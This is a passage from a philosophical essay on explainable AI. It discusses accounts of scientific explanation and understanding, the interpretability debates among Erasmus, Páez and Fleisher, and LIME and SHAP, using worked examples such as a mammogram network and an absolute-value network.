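Objectivists also distrust understanding because people can feel that they understand when they do not. The physicist Percy Bridgman thought that an explanation reduces a situation to elements so familiar that we stop being curious. Hempel replied that familiar things can need explaining and that the explanation may be unfamiliar. Everyone knows that the night sky is dark, but in 1826 the astronomer Heinrich Olbers argued that it should be uniformly bright if the universe is unchanging and evenly filled with stars. Hempel explains the darkness by the expansion of the universe, which weakens the light from distant stars. He also discusses people who accounted for telepathy by saying that minds are joined beneath the surface, like islands on a submarine continent. This image is familiar but gives no way to predict when telepathy should occur, so Hempel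 concludes that familiarity makes people content without giving them insight.

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, uses evidence from psychology to argue that the sense of understanding comes largely from two biases, one of which is hindsight. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Mao. Afterwards they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not. After three to six months, 84 percent showed the bias. Trout thinks scientists are in a similar position, because they construct explanations when they already know the result.

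The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff and two colleagues asked people which causes of death were more frequent in the United States and what odds they would give that they were right. Odds of 100 to 1 imply being right about 99 percent of the time, but people who gave those odds were right 73 percent of the time. Even at odds of 10,000 to 1 or more, they were right only 85 to 90 percent of the time. Trout says that a sense of understanding, like overconfidence, can make people stop looking for alternatives. Ptolemy was sure that the Earth stood at the centre of the universe, and Galen was presumably just as satisfied that black bile caused melancholy.

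Trout says the feeling of understanding should count in an explanation's favour only if it is at least positively correlated with accuracy, and he denies that it is. The figures on causes of death do not support his denial, because people who gave longer odds were right more often, though much less often than the odds implied. The study therefore shows that confidence is a poor but not worthless measure of accuracy. It also tested answers to factual questions. Trout sees no reason why answers to why-questions should be different, but he offers no direct evidence that they are the same.

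None of this refutes the pragmatic accounts, since Achinstein, Potochnik and Wilkenfeld do not identify understanding with a feeling. De Regt (2004) replies to Trout in a similar way in *Making sense of understanding*, defending a pragmatic conception of understanding that matters to scientific knowledge. He separates the feeling of understanding from understanding a phenomenon, and both from understanding a theory. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they have the skills to use it. One such skill, according to the summary of his account in Brain Inspired's *Understanding in Machines and Humans*, is making qualitative predictions without calculating. Someone who understands the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container makes the molecules hit its walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise. A theory's intelligibility varies with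 scientists' training, but not with how confident they feel.

Trout can accept much of this. His paper distinguishes genuine from counterfeit understanding, and he objects only to treating the feeling of understanding as a sign of genuine understanding when the explanation may be false. Strevens also accepts de Regt's skill as what people have when they understand a theory well enough to explain things with it, but he denies that everyone who understands a phenomenon needs that skill. Many people can follow an explanation of the tides that they could never have constructed from the theory of gravity. Even if scientists must find a theory intelligible before they can construct explanations with it, this concerns how they arrive at explanations, and an objectivist can still say that the finished explanation is an explanation whoever reads it, and even if no one does.

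De Regt's criterion does let us check whether someone understands without asking how she feels. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* similarly treats the range and precision of a person's predictions as a rough measure of understanding. The engineer could show the doctor an altered mammogram and ask her, before he runs the network, whether the classification will change and why. She might be unable to answer even if she has checked every line of the printout and feels sure she understands.

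## The case for separating interpretability from explainability

Erasmus and colleagues agree that a doctor can check every line of the printout without understanding the classification, but they say she still has an explanation of it. In their view, she needs an interpretation of that explanation.

Erasmus and colleagues developed this view to solve a puzzle about medical AI. Many researchers think accuracy trades off against explainability, because hard medical tasks call for complex networks, which seem less explainable. Many also think people need an explanation of a system's outputs before they can judge whether to trust it. Together, these beliefs imply that the more accurate a system is, the harder it is to judge whether it deserves trust. Erasmus and colleagues find this odd, since accuracy should count in favour of trust. They reject the belief that complexity makes a network less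 explainable.

### The indefeasibility thesis

Their indefeasibility thesis is that a phenomenon remains just as explainable when its explanation becomes more complex. They allow that a more complex explanation may be worse or harder to understand, but hold that it is still an explanation. They defend this by arguing that none of the four models of explanation limits how complex an explanation may be.

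The deductive-nomological model explains why a steel bearing moves across a table by citing a magnet brought near it and the law that magnets attract ferrous metals. One could replace that law with several laws of magnetic force and motion that jointly entail it, and add measurements of distance and friction. The new argument would be longer and less appealing, but its conclusion would still follow from true premises that include laws. Similarly, on the causal-mechanical and new mechanist models, adding newly discovered causal processes or parts of a mechanism makes an account harder to follow, but the account still describes what brought the event about.

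The inductive-statistical model fits the thesis less well. Adding a true premise can lower the probability of the explanandum, which Erasmus and colleagues say makes the explanation less successful. But elsewhere in the same paper they say that a gene mutation could not explain a patient's breast cancer if it gave her only a low probability of developing it. Hempel's model does require a high probability, so learning that the man without oxygen was lying in a very cold lake could leave his brain damage unexplained. They could reply that the new premise lowers the probability because of its content, not because it adds complexity, since an equally long premise might have raised the probability. This defends the thesis only as the claim that complexity by itself does not harm an explanation.

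The deductive-nomological model supports the thesis partly because it rules out so few explanations. Suppose someone cites the usual law to explain why a spoonful of salt dissolved, but adds that a wizard had hexed it. Erasmus and colleagues say that such irrelevant additions can make an explanation much worse, but that it is still an explanation. Critics of Hempel use hexed salt as a reason to reject his model.

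Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts the thesis for all four models but argues that it fails on another, Kitcher's unificationist model, a successor to Friedman's proposal. For Kitcher, science explains by reusing a few patterns of argument to derive many different facts. A pattern is like a form with blanks. Newton's laws have blanks for masses, positions and velocities, and physicists can fill them in differently to derive the orbits of planets, the path of a cannonball and the tides. A set of patterns explains better if it covers more kinds of phenomena, needs fewer patterns and has stricter rules for filling in the blanks. Prasetya finds that the mammogram network does well only on strictness, because nothing but pixel values can fill its blanks. It covers just one kind of phenomenon, and stating all its weights takes an enormous number of premises.

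Erasmus and Brunet (2022) reply in *Interpretability and Unification* that derivations from a less unifying set of patterns are still explanations, though less impressive ones. Kitcher could hardly accept this, since it would mean that deducing a flagpole's height from its shadow explains the height. He excludes that deduction because it belongs to a less unifying set.

Erasmus and Brunet are more convincing when they point out that AI researchers use the same methods and designs for many systems. The design behind the mammogram network can also sort photographs into more than a thousand categories. One could add that the weights could fill blanks in the pattern, as masses do in Newton's laws, instead of serving as its premises. The pattern would then be that each node multiplies, adds and applies a function, which covers a vast range of networks. But anyone who used it to derive a single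 classification would still have to accept millions of weights as brute facts, whereas an astronomer needs only a few masses, positions and velocities. Prasetya concludes that people should ask in what sense AI systems are explainable, and Erasmus and Brunet agree.

### Explaining one classification

The mammogram network's developers used 58,894 images from 39,272 women. In tests before clinical use, the network agreed with the experts' classification only 77 percent of the time across the four density classes, and 87 percent of the time when choosing only between dense and non-dense. Agreement on the two-way choice rose to 94 percent in the clinic. Erasmus and colleagues sketch an explanation using each of the four models of explanation, although one of these sketches explains something different from the other three.

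| Model | Explanandum | Explanans |
|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological | The network classed this image as dense | The pixel values, the weights and connections, and the rule that the class with the highest number is the output |
| Inductive-statistical | The network usually agrees with the experts | The training procedure and the training images |
| Causal-mechanical | The network classed this image as dense | The processing of the image in each layer and the signals that pass between nodes |
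| New mechanist | The network classed this image as dense | The nodes and layers, what they do, how they are connected, and the conditions at the start and end |

A mechanist must also choose a level of description. She could describe only the input image and the output class, or the nodes and connections, or the electrical circuits of the computer. Erasmus and colleagues would stop at the nodes and connections unless something in the hardware turned out to affect the classification.

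Erasmus and colleagues treat these explanations as texts, since people who call for explainable AI are asking for texts. They do not rely on the ontic conception, which would make every network explainable merely because it exists. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, considers their claim that networks are explainable either trivial or false, partly because he denies that a list of weights is a set of laws. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* raises a related worry, that philosophers developed accounts of explanation mainly for concrete phenomena, whereas a network is a mathematical model. But a hospital computer's classification of a particular patient's image is a concrete event, so the worry applies more to explanations of the network as a whole than to explanations of one output.

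### Turning one explanation into another

Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as "something that one does to an explanation to make it more understandable". Interpreting an explanation produces a second explanation, and the first is interpretable if someone can produce the second. They treat phrases such as "interpreting data" as shorthand for interpreting an explanation that involves the data. In Zhong's account, by contrast, an analyst can interpret data before anyone has explained anything.

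Whether the second explanation is more understandable depends on the reader. Erasmus and colleagues therefore say that we must decide which features of explanations produce understanding before we can judge whether an interpretation has succeeded. They leave that question to other theories and classify interpretations in three ways.

An interpretation can be partial or total. A partial one may keep the explanandum and explain it differently, for example by replacing a long deduction with a shorter one. A total one changes every part, including the explanandum. Suppose an explanation of what the network responds to mentions a variable v throughout, and an investigator discovers that v stands for tissue that looks white on the X-ray. Substituting "white tissue" for v gives an explanation of why white tissue matters to the classification. In a total interpretation the two explananda must be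 suitably related, or understanding the new one would not help with the old.

An interpretation can also be global or local. A local interpretation explains only part of what the original explanation did. For example, Newton's law of gravitation covers the pull between every pair of planets, while a version restricted to the Earth covers only the pull between the Earth and each of the other planets.

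Finally, an interpretation can be approximative or isomorphic. An approximative interpretation substitutes something simpler that gives nearly the same results, such as a surrogate model. An isomorphic one substitutes an exact equivalent in a more familiar form, much as a translation helps someone who cannot read the original language.

### A network that removes minus signs

Erasmus and colleagues use a network that outputs the absolute value of its input, |x|, which is the number without any minus sign. For inputs from −1 to 1, two nodes and an output are enough. One node receives x and the other receives −x. Each node replaces negative numbers with zero, and the output is the sum of the two results. For x = −0.4, the nodes give 0 and 0.4, so the output is 0.4.

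For positive inputs, the node that receives −x always outputs zero, so the whole calculation reduces to f(x) = x. This local interpretation is exact for every positive input but doesn't cover negative ones.

Someone who wants to cover the whole range with one straight line has to approximate. Let the line be g(x) = a + bx, with a and b chosen to make the mean squared error as small as possible. The graph of |x| is symmetrical about zero, so the best line has no slope, and b = 0. The best constant is the average value of |x|, which is 1/2. Its error is

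½ ∫₋₁¹ (|x| − ½)² dx = ∫₀¹ (x − ½)² dx = 1/12

This global approximation is as simple as a formula can be, but it wrongly suggests that the input has no effect on the output, which the input alone determines. An isomorphic interpretation would be the instruction "if x is negative, change its sign; otherwise leave it alone", which is exact everywhere and easier to follow than the nodes.

A decision tree can also approximate the network by dividing the range into equal intervals and giving one constant for each.

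| Number of intervals | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 1/48 |
| 8 | 1/192 |

Two intervals are no better than a single constant, because the average on each side of zero is still 1/2. After that, each doubling of the number of intervals cuts the error to a quarter. Erasmus and colleagues report the same conflict with real networks. A tree can imitate a network as closely as we like, but trees that imitate useful networks tend to be very large, so they lose the gain in understanding that comes from simplicity. *NeuroRule* (2026) describes a similar method that imitates a network with a set of rules. Rules developed from synthetic data alone were less accurate than those developed from real samples.

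### LIME and SHAP

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a widely used method meant to explain single outputs of a complex model.

1. A program divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. It makes many copies of the image, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs the network on every copy and records the number for "dense".
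4. It gives copies more weight the closer they are to the original image.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded number from the patches present, using only a few patches.

The chosen model g is the one that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the network, πₓ is the weighting by closeness, L measures how badly g imitates f near the image, and Ω measures how complex g is. The doctor would see perhaps ten patches, each with a number for how much it counted towards "dense" or against it.

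Such an explanation can reveal things that readers would miss in a complete list of weights. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that classified newsgroup messages as being about Christianity or atheism with 94 percent accuracy. Using LIME, they found that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

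In the typology, LIME gives local and approximative interpretations. But LIME's linear model is false of the network, and deductive-nomological explanations require true premises. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) says that an approximating model shows one way the black box might work, rather than how it does work. Erasmus and colleagues need to answer this problem because they say that an explanation must accurately map onto the world.

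One answer is to use as a premise the claim that the linear model approximates the network. Suppose the network's four numbers are probabilities that add up to 1, the linear model gives 0.88 for "dense", and near this image the linear model stays within 0.05 of the network. Then the network's number for "dense" is at least 0.83 and no other class can have more than 0.17, so the network classifies the image as "dense". This is a deduction from true premises, though it doesn't describe the steps inside the network.

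The other method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They say a complex model cannot serve as its own best explanation because it is hard to understand. Erasmus and colleagues could accept this, since it is a claim about how good an explanation is. SHAP starts with the model's average output and divides the difference between the actual output and this average among the features of the input. Suppose the average is 0.3 and the output for this input is 0.9. If we knew only feature A, we would expect 0.5, and if we knew only feature B, 0.4. The credit for each feature depends on which we learn first, so SHAP averages over the possible orders.

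| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The credits add up to 0.6, the difference between 0.9 and 0.3. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one way of dividing the credit has this property and two others they consider desirable.

LIME measures the distance between inputs and approximates the network near one of them. Erasmus and colleagues describe SHAP the same way, but SHAP weights combinations of features by how many features they contain, not by how close they are to the original input. Its total exactly matches the network's output for the input being explained. SHAP is local because it explains one output, but it approximates the network only for other combinations of features.

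The difference matters even for a function as simple as |x|. At x = 0.2, a version of LIME that looked only at nearby inputs would give a slope of 1, meaning that the output rises with x. If all inputs from −1 to 1 are equally likely, the average output is 0.5, so SHAP gives x a credit of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The two numbers have opposite signs, but both are correct, because LIME measures how the output would change and SHAP measures how it differs from the average. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between such methods to assumptions of this kind. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings of the features. A doctor who receives a "local interpretation" therefore also needs to know what it measures.

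### Replies to the pragmatists

Erasmus and colleagues anticipate the objection that the printout does not guarantee understanding and so is not an explanation. They cite van Fraassen, Achinstein and Potochnik as critics of the traditional models, but only Potochnik would make this objection. Van Fraassen would ask which question the printout answers, and Achinstein would accept that an engineer who sends it in good faith is explaining.

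They reply that their view is compatible with pluralism about explanation. People can choose whichever model suits their aims, so context can guide that choice without being part of what an explanation is. This partly accommodates van Fraassen, who also thinks context determines what kind of answer people need. But pluralism does not favour definitions that leave out the audience. A consistent pluralist would also have to consider Kitcher's and Potochnik's accounts, under which some outputs may not be explainable.

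They also argue that the traditional models share a structure, in which some process connects an explanans to an explanandum, and that this makes interpretation easy to define. Pragmatists accept the structure but add conditions to it, so their definition would have to be more complicated, though not by much. A pragmatist could define interpretation as turning an accurate text that people cannot understand into one they can, and count only the new text as an explanation. In any case, a definition's convenience is weak evidence that it is correct.

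The reply they consider most important depends on the relation between explanation and understanding. Following de Regt, Strevens and Khalifa, they hold that understanding a phenomenon requires having an explanation of it. Understanding also requires the person to meet a further condition, such as grasping the explanation, so an engineer may understand an account that a radiologist does not. They conclude that people can explain things they cannot understand, and that failing to give understanding is not a tenable reason to deny that something is an explanation.

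The claim that understanding requires an explanation does not support this conclusion. As they correctly say, it does not imply that every explanation can give understanding, but it does not imply that some explanations cannot, either. Similarly, every triangle with three equal sides has three equal angles, and the converse is also true, but it does not follow from that fact alone.

The differences between people are better evidence. If the engineer understands an account and the radiologist does not, the account still seems to be an explanation. This counts against the view that an explanation must produce understanding in everyone who receives it. But Potochnik requires only that an explanation be able to create human understanding, and this account meets that requirement because the engineer understands it. To refute her, Erasmus and colleagues would need an explanation that no human could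 understand.

The indefeasibility thesis does not answer Potochnik's objection, because it assumes that she is wrong. According to the thesis, adding true details to an explanation never stops it from being an explanation. An explanation that everyone understands would therefore still be one after it had grown too complex for anybody. But the thesis is based on models that contain no condition about audiences. Potochnik has such a condition, so she can say that the text stops being an explanation at some point even if no single detail makes the difference, just as a suitcase eventually becomes too heavy to carry even if no single item makes it so.

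Erasmus and colleagues' theory of interpretation may bring the two sides closer. If someone can turn the printout into an account that people understand, then in a sense the printout can create understanding through an intermediate step. Potochnik does not say whether that is enough. A recording played at a hundred times its normal speed contains a whole speech, and a technician can slow it down until people can follow it, but it would be strange to say that the fast version can inform its listeners. If intermediate steps count, every interpretable explanation meets her demand, and the two sides disagree only about accounts that nobody could ever interpret. If they do not count, what Erasmus and colleagues call interpreting the explanation of an output is, for her, explaining that output for the first time.

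### Accuracy and explainability

If Erasmus and colleagues are right, nobody has to choose between an accurate network and an explainable one. The puzzle about trust is harder to dismiss, because a doctor who wants an explanation so that she can judge an output needs one she can understand. The argument that led to the puzzle works equally well with "understandable" in place of "explainable". Erasmus and colleagues accept that any trade-off is between accuracy and understanding, and they propose keeping the complex network and interpreting its explanations.

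No definition can settle whether understandable models are less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions people should use models they can understand from the start, and that with some extra work these can generally be about as accurate as opaque ones. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) supports this with the experience of Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring. He tried many ways of making his models more complex, but none improved their performance on test data, and his interpretable models did slightly better than the opaque ones.

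*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found that an interpretable model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, performed slightly worse than a black box. The probability of scoring a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one was 0.917 for the black box and 0.900 for the interpretable model.

Understandable models can also have drawbacks other than lower accuracy. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), one method of finding smaller and clearer decision trees took up to a hundred times as much computing time as the usual method. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, building an interpretable model that matches a black box takes specialist work. Some developers compromise with hybrids like those in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026), in which a simple tree handles the easy inputs and passes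 the rest to a black box. As the tree passes on more inputs, the hybrid becomes more accurate but less interpretable. Erasmus and colleagues would call all the hybrid's outputs explainable, including those from the black box.

Interpreting a complex network after training leaves its accuracy untouched, but a simpler interpretation usually matches the network less closely, as with the decision trees for |x|. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* measured this loss by predicting outcomes from the explanations alone, and these predictions were only a little less accurate than the black box's own. That result is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep the network and interpret it, but it shows only how much predictive information the explanations preserve, not whether they match the network's own steps.

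## The case for defining both terms by understanding

Erasmus and colleagues would let a hospital keep its complex network, count it as explainable, and look for someone to interpret the explanation. Páez objects in *Axe the X in XAI* ("XAI" stands for explainable AI) that calling a network explainable is either trivial or false. If an explanation is whatever causes, parts or states produced an output, known or unknown, then every network has one, and the doctor learns nothing from being told so. If an explanation is an explanatory text, it has to be true (the factivity condition), and he denies that anyone can always write a true text about the source of an output. He would drop the word "explanation" here and ask whether people understand the system.

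Erasmus and colleagues use "explanation" to mean a text, so the charge of triviality doesn't apply to them. The dispute is over whether true texts about a network are available.

### Are the weights laws?

Páez concentrates on the deductive-nomological model, which needs at least one law. He first considers laws that connect kinds of input with outputs, such as "the network classes every image of dense tissue as dense". He is right that no such law is true, since the network makes mistakes. He also says a bank's system may give different predictions for the same inputs. That can happen if the bank trains the system twice, because training involves chance. But once trained, an ordinary classifier always gives the same output for the same input. Páez relies on this later in the chapter, when he says a trained model does not behave stochastically.

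Erasmus and colleagues looked for laws in the weights. Páez objects that for Hempel a law must be general, so a finite list of particular facts, such as the weights of one machine, is not a law however long it is. The objection is correct, but it shows only that the weights are in the wrong part of the argument. They can be listed with the pixel values as conditions, and the general premise can be that every node in a network of this design multiplies, adds and applies its function. A critic could reply that this rule is mathematics, not a law of nature. But the deduction still needs the empirical generalisation that computers of this kind carry out such instructions correctly, which engineers rely on as they do other regularities in how materials behave.

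Páez objects to the causal models on the grounds that a network is a mathematical object, so talk of signals passing between nodes is only an analogy. He places the real causes in the hardware and thinks nobody could match them to the operations of the network's layers. This is too strong, because the hospital's computer stores every weight in its memory, and an engineer can change a stored number, run the same mammogram again and see whether the class changes. On James Woodward's account of causation, a weight is a cause if changing it in this way regularly changes the output. Páez himself thinks Woodward's approach would suit networks better than the causal models that Erasmus and colleagues chose.

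### Can anyone check the weights?

The other main argument is about truth. Many settings of the weights fit the same training data about equally well, and some compute exactly the same function. In the small network that removes minus signs, for example, an engineer can swap the two nodes, or double the weight into a node and halve the weight out of it, without changing any output. Páez infers that nobody can verify which of the equivalent settings produced an output, and therefore that nobody can write a true explanatory text about it.

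Data that fail to determine a network's weights are a problem only for people who must infer the weights from the data. An engineer who has the network can print every number in it, including those in the "hidden" layers, which are simply the layers between input and output. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, grants that programmers know all the fundamental details of how a network works. He says they lack knowledge of why it does what it does.

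Part of the objection still applies to people without access to a network's weights. If a company keeps its weights secret, a hospital that buys the network has to trust the company that the printout is accurate. The printout may still be true, which is all that factivity requires, but the hospital cannot check it.

A more serious difficulty is that a true description of the weights may not answer the doctor's question. She wants to know what about the tissue led to "dense". Páez points out that in a non-linear system the effect of one input depends on the others. Suppose a node adds two inputs, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero. Raising the first input from 0 to 1 changes nothing if the second is 0, but raises the output by 1 if the second is 1. Similarly, how much a patch of the image counts towards "dense" may depend on the rest of the image, so there may be no single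 amount to report. Erasmus and colleagues can still claim that the network is explainable, but the explanation they can guarantee is in terms of pixels and weights.

Researchers can sometimes also make true statements about features. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig 2025) describes how particle physicists investigated a network that separates signals from background noise. Adding certain physical quantities to its training data hardly improved its performance, but removing the information about them from the data ruined it. The network had evidently been extracting that information by itself. The experiments established a fact about what the network used, though not how it extracted it.

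### Must a surrogate be false?

The doctor might learn about features more directly from a surrogate model, and she could enter one patient's details to get an explanation of a single output. Páez replies that this gives up factivity, because surrogates are always false. He quotes Cynthia Rudin, who argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that such explanations "must be wrong". She reasoned that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would equal that model, and nobody would need the original.

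The argument confuses producing the same outputs with doing the same calculation. The instruction "if x is negative, change its sign" matches every output of the small network that removes minus signs, but it calculates them differently. Rudin is right that such an equivalent would make the network unnecessary, but that would be an advantage, and it doesn't prove that no equivalent can exist. Nobody may ever find one for a network that reads mammograms. Useful surrogates for large networks are therefore usually false as descriptions of those networks, though a claim that a surrogate's outputs stay within a certain distance of the network's can be strictly true.

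### Understanding as successful use

Páez had already proposed in his 2019 paper on the pragmatic turn that researchers should aim at understanding instead of explanation, for three reasons. First, people can understand something through a theory that is strictly false, as engineers do when they use Newton's physics to understand why a bridge collapsed. Second, aiming at understanding draws attention to a system's users, who will never have a computer scientist's expertise. Third, an explanation doesn't by itself produce trust, which depends on what people stand to lose as well as on what they know.

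At that time Páez described understanding as a mental state that required some grasp of how the parts of a system depend on one another. He contrasted this with functional understanding, which concerns what something is for and how its outputs vary with its inputs. An alarm clock beeps because a circuit has closed, and also because its owner set it for seven. Someone who knows only the second fact has a functional understanding of the beep. Páez thought functional understanding was not enough for AI. A system can be accurate on past data because of patterns that won't continue, and when it makes a harmful mistake, its past accuracy doesn't help anyone decide who was at fault.

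In the later chapter, Páez follows de Regt and two other philosophers of science, Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, in treating understanding as an achievement that people show by what they can do. Someone who understands a system can work out what would have happened if things had been different, and may be able to repair, improve, profit from or game the system. The change makes understanding testable, because an examiner can check performance without guessing at a person's mental state.

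Successful use is not always good evidence of understanding, though. A job applicant may hear from a friend that adding the word "leadership" to a CV gets it past a company's screening program. She can now game the program, but she understands very little about it. Páez allows that understanding comes in degrees, and he could require success across a range of new situations, which her trick would not give her.

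Both works recommend surrogates of the whole system over methods that deal with one output at a time. A rejected borrower might learn from a common single-output method that a slightly higher income would have changed the result. Páez says this shows people how to change the output but not why it changes. A surrogate such as a decision tree lets people follow other branches and see how the features combine.

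However, the features combine that way in the tree, and not necessarily in the network. In 2019 Páez thought that knowing how outputs vary with inputs was not enough, but a surrogate trained only on a network's inputs and outputs contains no other information about it. His chapter calls the relation between the two models functional similarity, which seems to accept what he had earlier found inadequate. His chief example, a short list of if-then rules for estimating the risk of a stroke, doesn't help either. The list performed about as well as some opaque methods, but its designers derived the rules from data about patients, so it isn't a surrogate for another model. It supports Rudin's advice to use understandable models from the start.

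### Definitions that mention a person

Fleisher keeps the word "explainable", which Páez would discard, and defines both it and "interpretable" by understanding:

- A model is interpretable for a person if and only if that person can understand it to a sufficient degree.
- A model is explainable to a person if and only if it comes with a method whose output gives an explanation that puts the person in a position to understand why the system made its decision.

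He defines "transparent" the same way as "interpretable". He has in mind the people who develop a system, those who deploy it and, most importantly, those affected by its decisions.

Under these definitions, the mammogram network is not interpretable to the doctor, and the printout does not make it explainable to her. It might become explainable to her if the hospital added LIME, which marks the patches of an image that counted for or against a classification, and the marked image put her in a position to understand the output. Erasmus and colleagues hold that the network was already explainable without LIME, and that LIME interprets the explanation. Taken literally, Fleisher's definitions also imply that a three-branch decision tree is not explainable without some further method, even if everyone can follow it. He could avoid this odd result by letting a simple model count as its own explanation.

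The disagreement about what explanations are is smaller than these verdicts suggest. Fleisher adopts Potochnik's view that explanations are communications meant to help an audience understand, but he adds that other kinds may exist. He claims only that people who ask for explainable AI want the communicative kind. Erasmus and colleagues could accept this claim and call what these people want an interpretation. But a hospital that promised "explainable" software would still have to give its doctors different things under the two definitions.

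### Surrogates as idealisations

If a surrogate is false, how can it help anyone understand? Critics have called what it gives people "ersatz understanding". Fleisher restates their objection as an argument:

1. A surrogate computes a different function from the original model.
2. It sometimes gives a different output.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't give a significant degree of understanding.
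4. So surrogates don't give a significant degree of understanding.

He accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because scientific models often have both faults. The ideal gas law is PV = nRT, where P is pressure, V volume, n the amount of gas, T temperature and R a constant. It treats molecules as if they took up no space and didn't attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects for both. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, they give these pressures:

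| Volume | Ideal gas law | Van der Waals equation |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6 litres | 1.00 atmospheres | 1.00 atmospheres |
| 0.5 litres | 49.2 atmospheres | 39.5 atmospheres |

The false assumptions make almost no difference at the larger volume, and a student who learns the simple law understands something about gases. The law's answer is about a quarter too high at the smaller volume.

Fleisher finds three benefits of idealisation in LIME. Its linear model is simple enough for a person to compute. It greys out patches of an image to show that they make no important difference. And it focuses on small changes to the input, which are the ones a borrower, for example, could make. LIME's false model can also lead people to true conclusions. In one case, it revealed that a program for telling wolves from huskies was responding to the snow in the background of the pictures.

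The flagging is less clear than he suggests. Physicists who set the attraction between molecules to zero mean that it hardly matters in the conditions they are describing. LIME shows only a limited number of patches, so a grey patch may have had no effect, or a real effect too small to make the list. It may also matter only when larger changes are made elsewhere in the image, and the doctor can't tell from the grey which of these is true.

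### Where does the idealisation fail?

More generally, users of a surrogate usually don't know its limits, whereas physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law breaks down. Fleisher himself says that the law's limits are well understood. Brent Mittelstadt and two colleagues, whom Páez quotes, warn that an approximation is at best incomprehensible and at worst misleading to people who don't know where it stops being reliable.

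An explanation may give little warning of where it fails. For the network that removes minus signs, LIME can fit the line g(x) = x near x = 0.2. This line is exact for every positive input, but at x = −0.2 it gives −0.2 and the network gives 0.2. Nothing in the equation indicates that it fails below zero, and someone who had tested it only on positive numbers would have no reason to doubt it.

Fleisher replies that scientific models generally leave us in this position. Biologists can understand how sharing evolved among bats only through models, which they judge by how well the models fit the evidence and predict new observations. He says people should judge surrogates by the same standards. He concedes that many surrogates may not meet them yet, since LIME and SHAP can identify different features as important and small adversarial changes can defeat some methods.

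His position is stronger than he claims in one respect. Engineers can run a network on as many new inputs as they like and record where the surrogate's outputs differ from the network's, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of bats. Boge and Mosig require such testing. They argue that scientists who want to learn from the outputs of explanation methods should hold those outputs to the same standard as other scientific explanations. So there is no objection in principle to learning from false surrogates. But the tests help the doctor only if the engineers tell her the results, and a marked image that reaches her without them may leave her worse off than no image.

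Matching a model's outputs isn't always enough, either. Fleisher says that a bank that tells an applicant her income was too low has given her the explanation she is owed only if her low income actually drove the decision. A surrogate might predict every refusal correctly from income while the bank's model relied on postcodes that correlate with income. The surrogate would be an excellent idealisation for forecasting refusals, but it would give the applicant a false reason for hers.

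### Which abilities does understanding require?

Fleisher leaves open what counts as understanding "to a sufficient degree". Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose to answer such questions by listing abilities rather than defining understanding in general. They want an account that several disciplines can share, that fits different situations, that lets experimenters measure understanding, and that connects understanding with aims such as fairness. They group the abilities into six clusters. The table gives examples for the mammogram network.

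| Cluster | A possible example |
|---|---|
| Recognising | Knowing what a highlighted patch stands for |
| Assessing | Judging whether the network relied on suitable features |
| Predicting | Saying how the network will class an altered image |
| Intervening | Changing something so that the class changes as intended |
| Explaining | Telling a patient why her image received its class |
| Designing | Building a network that avoids a known mistake |

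Different people need different abilities. In an example that Speith and colleagues use throughout, a program ranks job applicants and a manager decides whom to interview. A rejected applicant may want to understand one result. The manager needs to know how the program uses information about applicants to answer for her decisions, and a developer who wants to improve the program needs to know how the code produces the ranking. The developer might be able to redesign the program but not to tell the applicant anything useful. So a single score for how understandable a system is would leave out most of what matters.

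Listing abilities makes Páez's idea of success more exact, and it helps with the case of the applicant who games a screening program, since she can intervene but can't assess or explain. The list doesn't settle whether understanding consists in these abilities or whether they are only evidence of it. Strevens would say that people have the abilities because they have grasped an explanation.

### A model for coma patients

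Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, make purpose part of the definition. A system is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience information that lets it draw the inferences it needs for the purposes at issue in the conversation, which may not be the audience's own. Mo may say he understands his fridge because he can keep food cold in it, but when it breaks and needs repair, he may say he doesn't understand it.

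Their main example is a program that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within a year. Researchers developed it using data from patients at a military hospital in Beijing. It uses brain scans and a few clinical details, and its predictions were correct for 88 percent of patients outside the original group. Eight patients regained consciousness after doctors had scored them below the legal threshold for withdrawing life support, and the program correctly predicted recovery for seven of them. The program is a linear function of nine features, most of them measures of activity in known brain areas or of the connections between them. Its developers called it interpretable.

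| Purpose | What the audience must be able to infer | Nyrup and Robinson's verdict |
|---|---|---|
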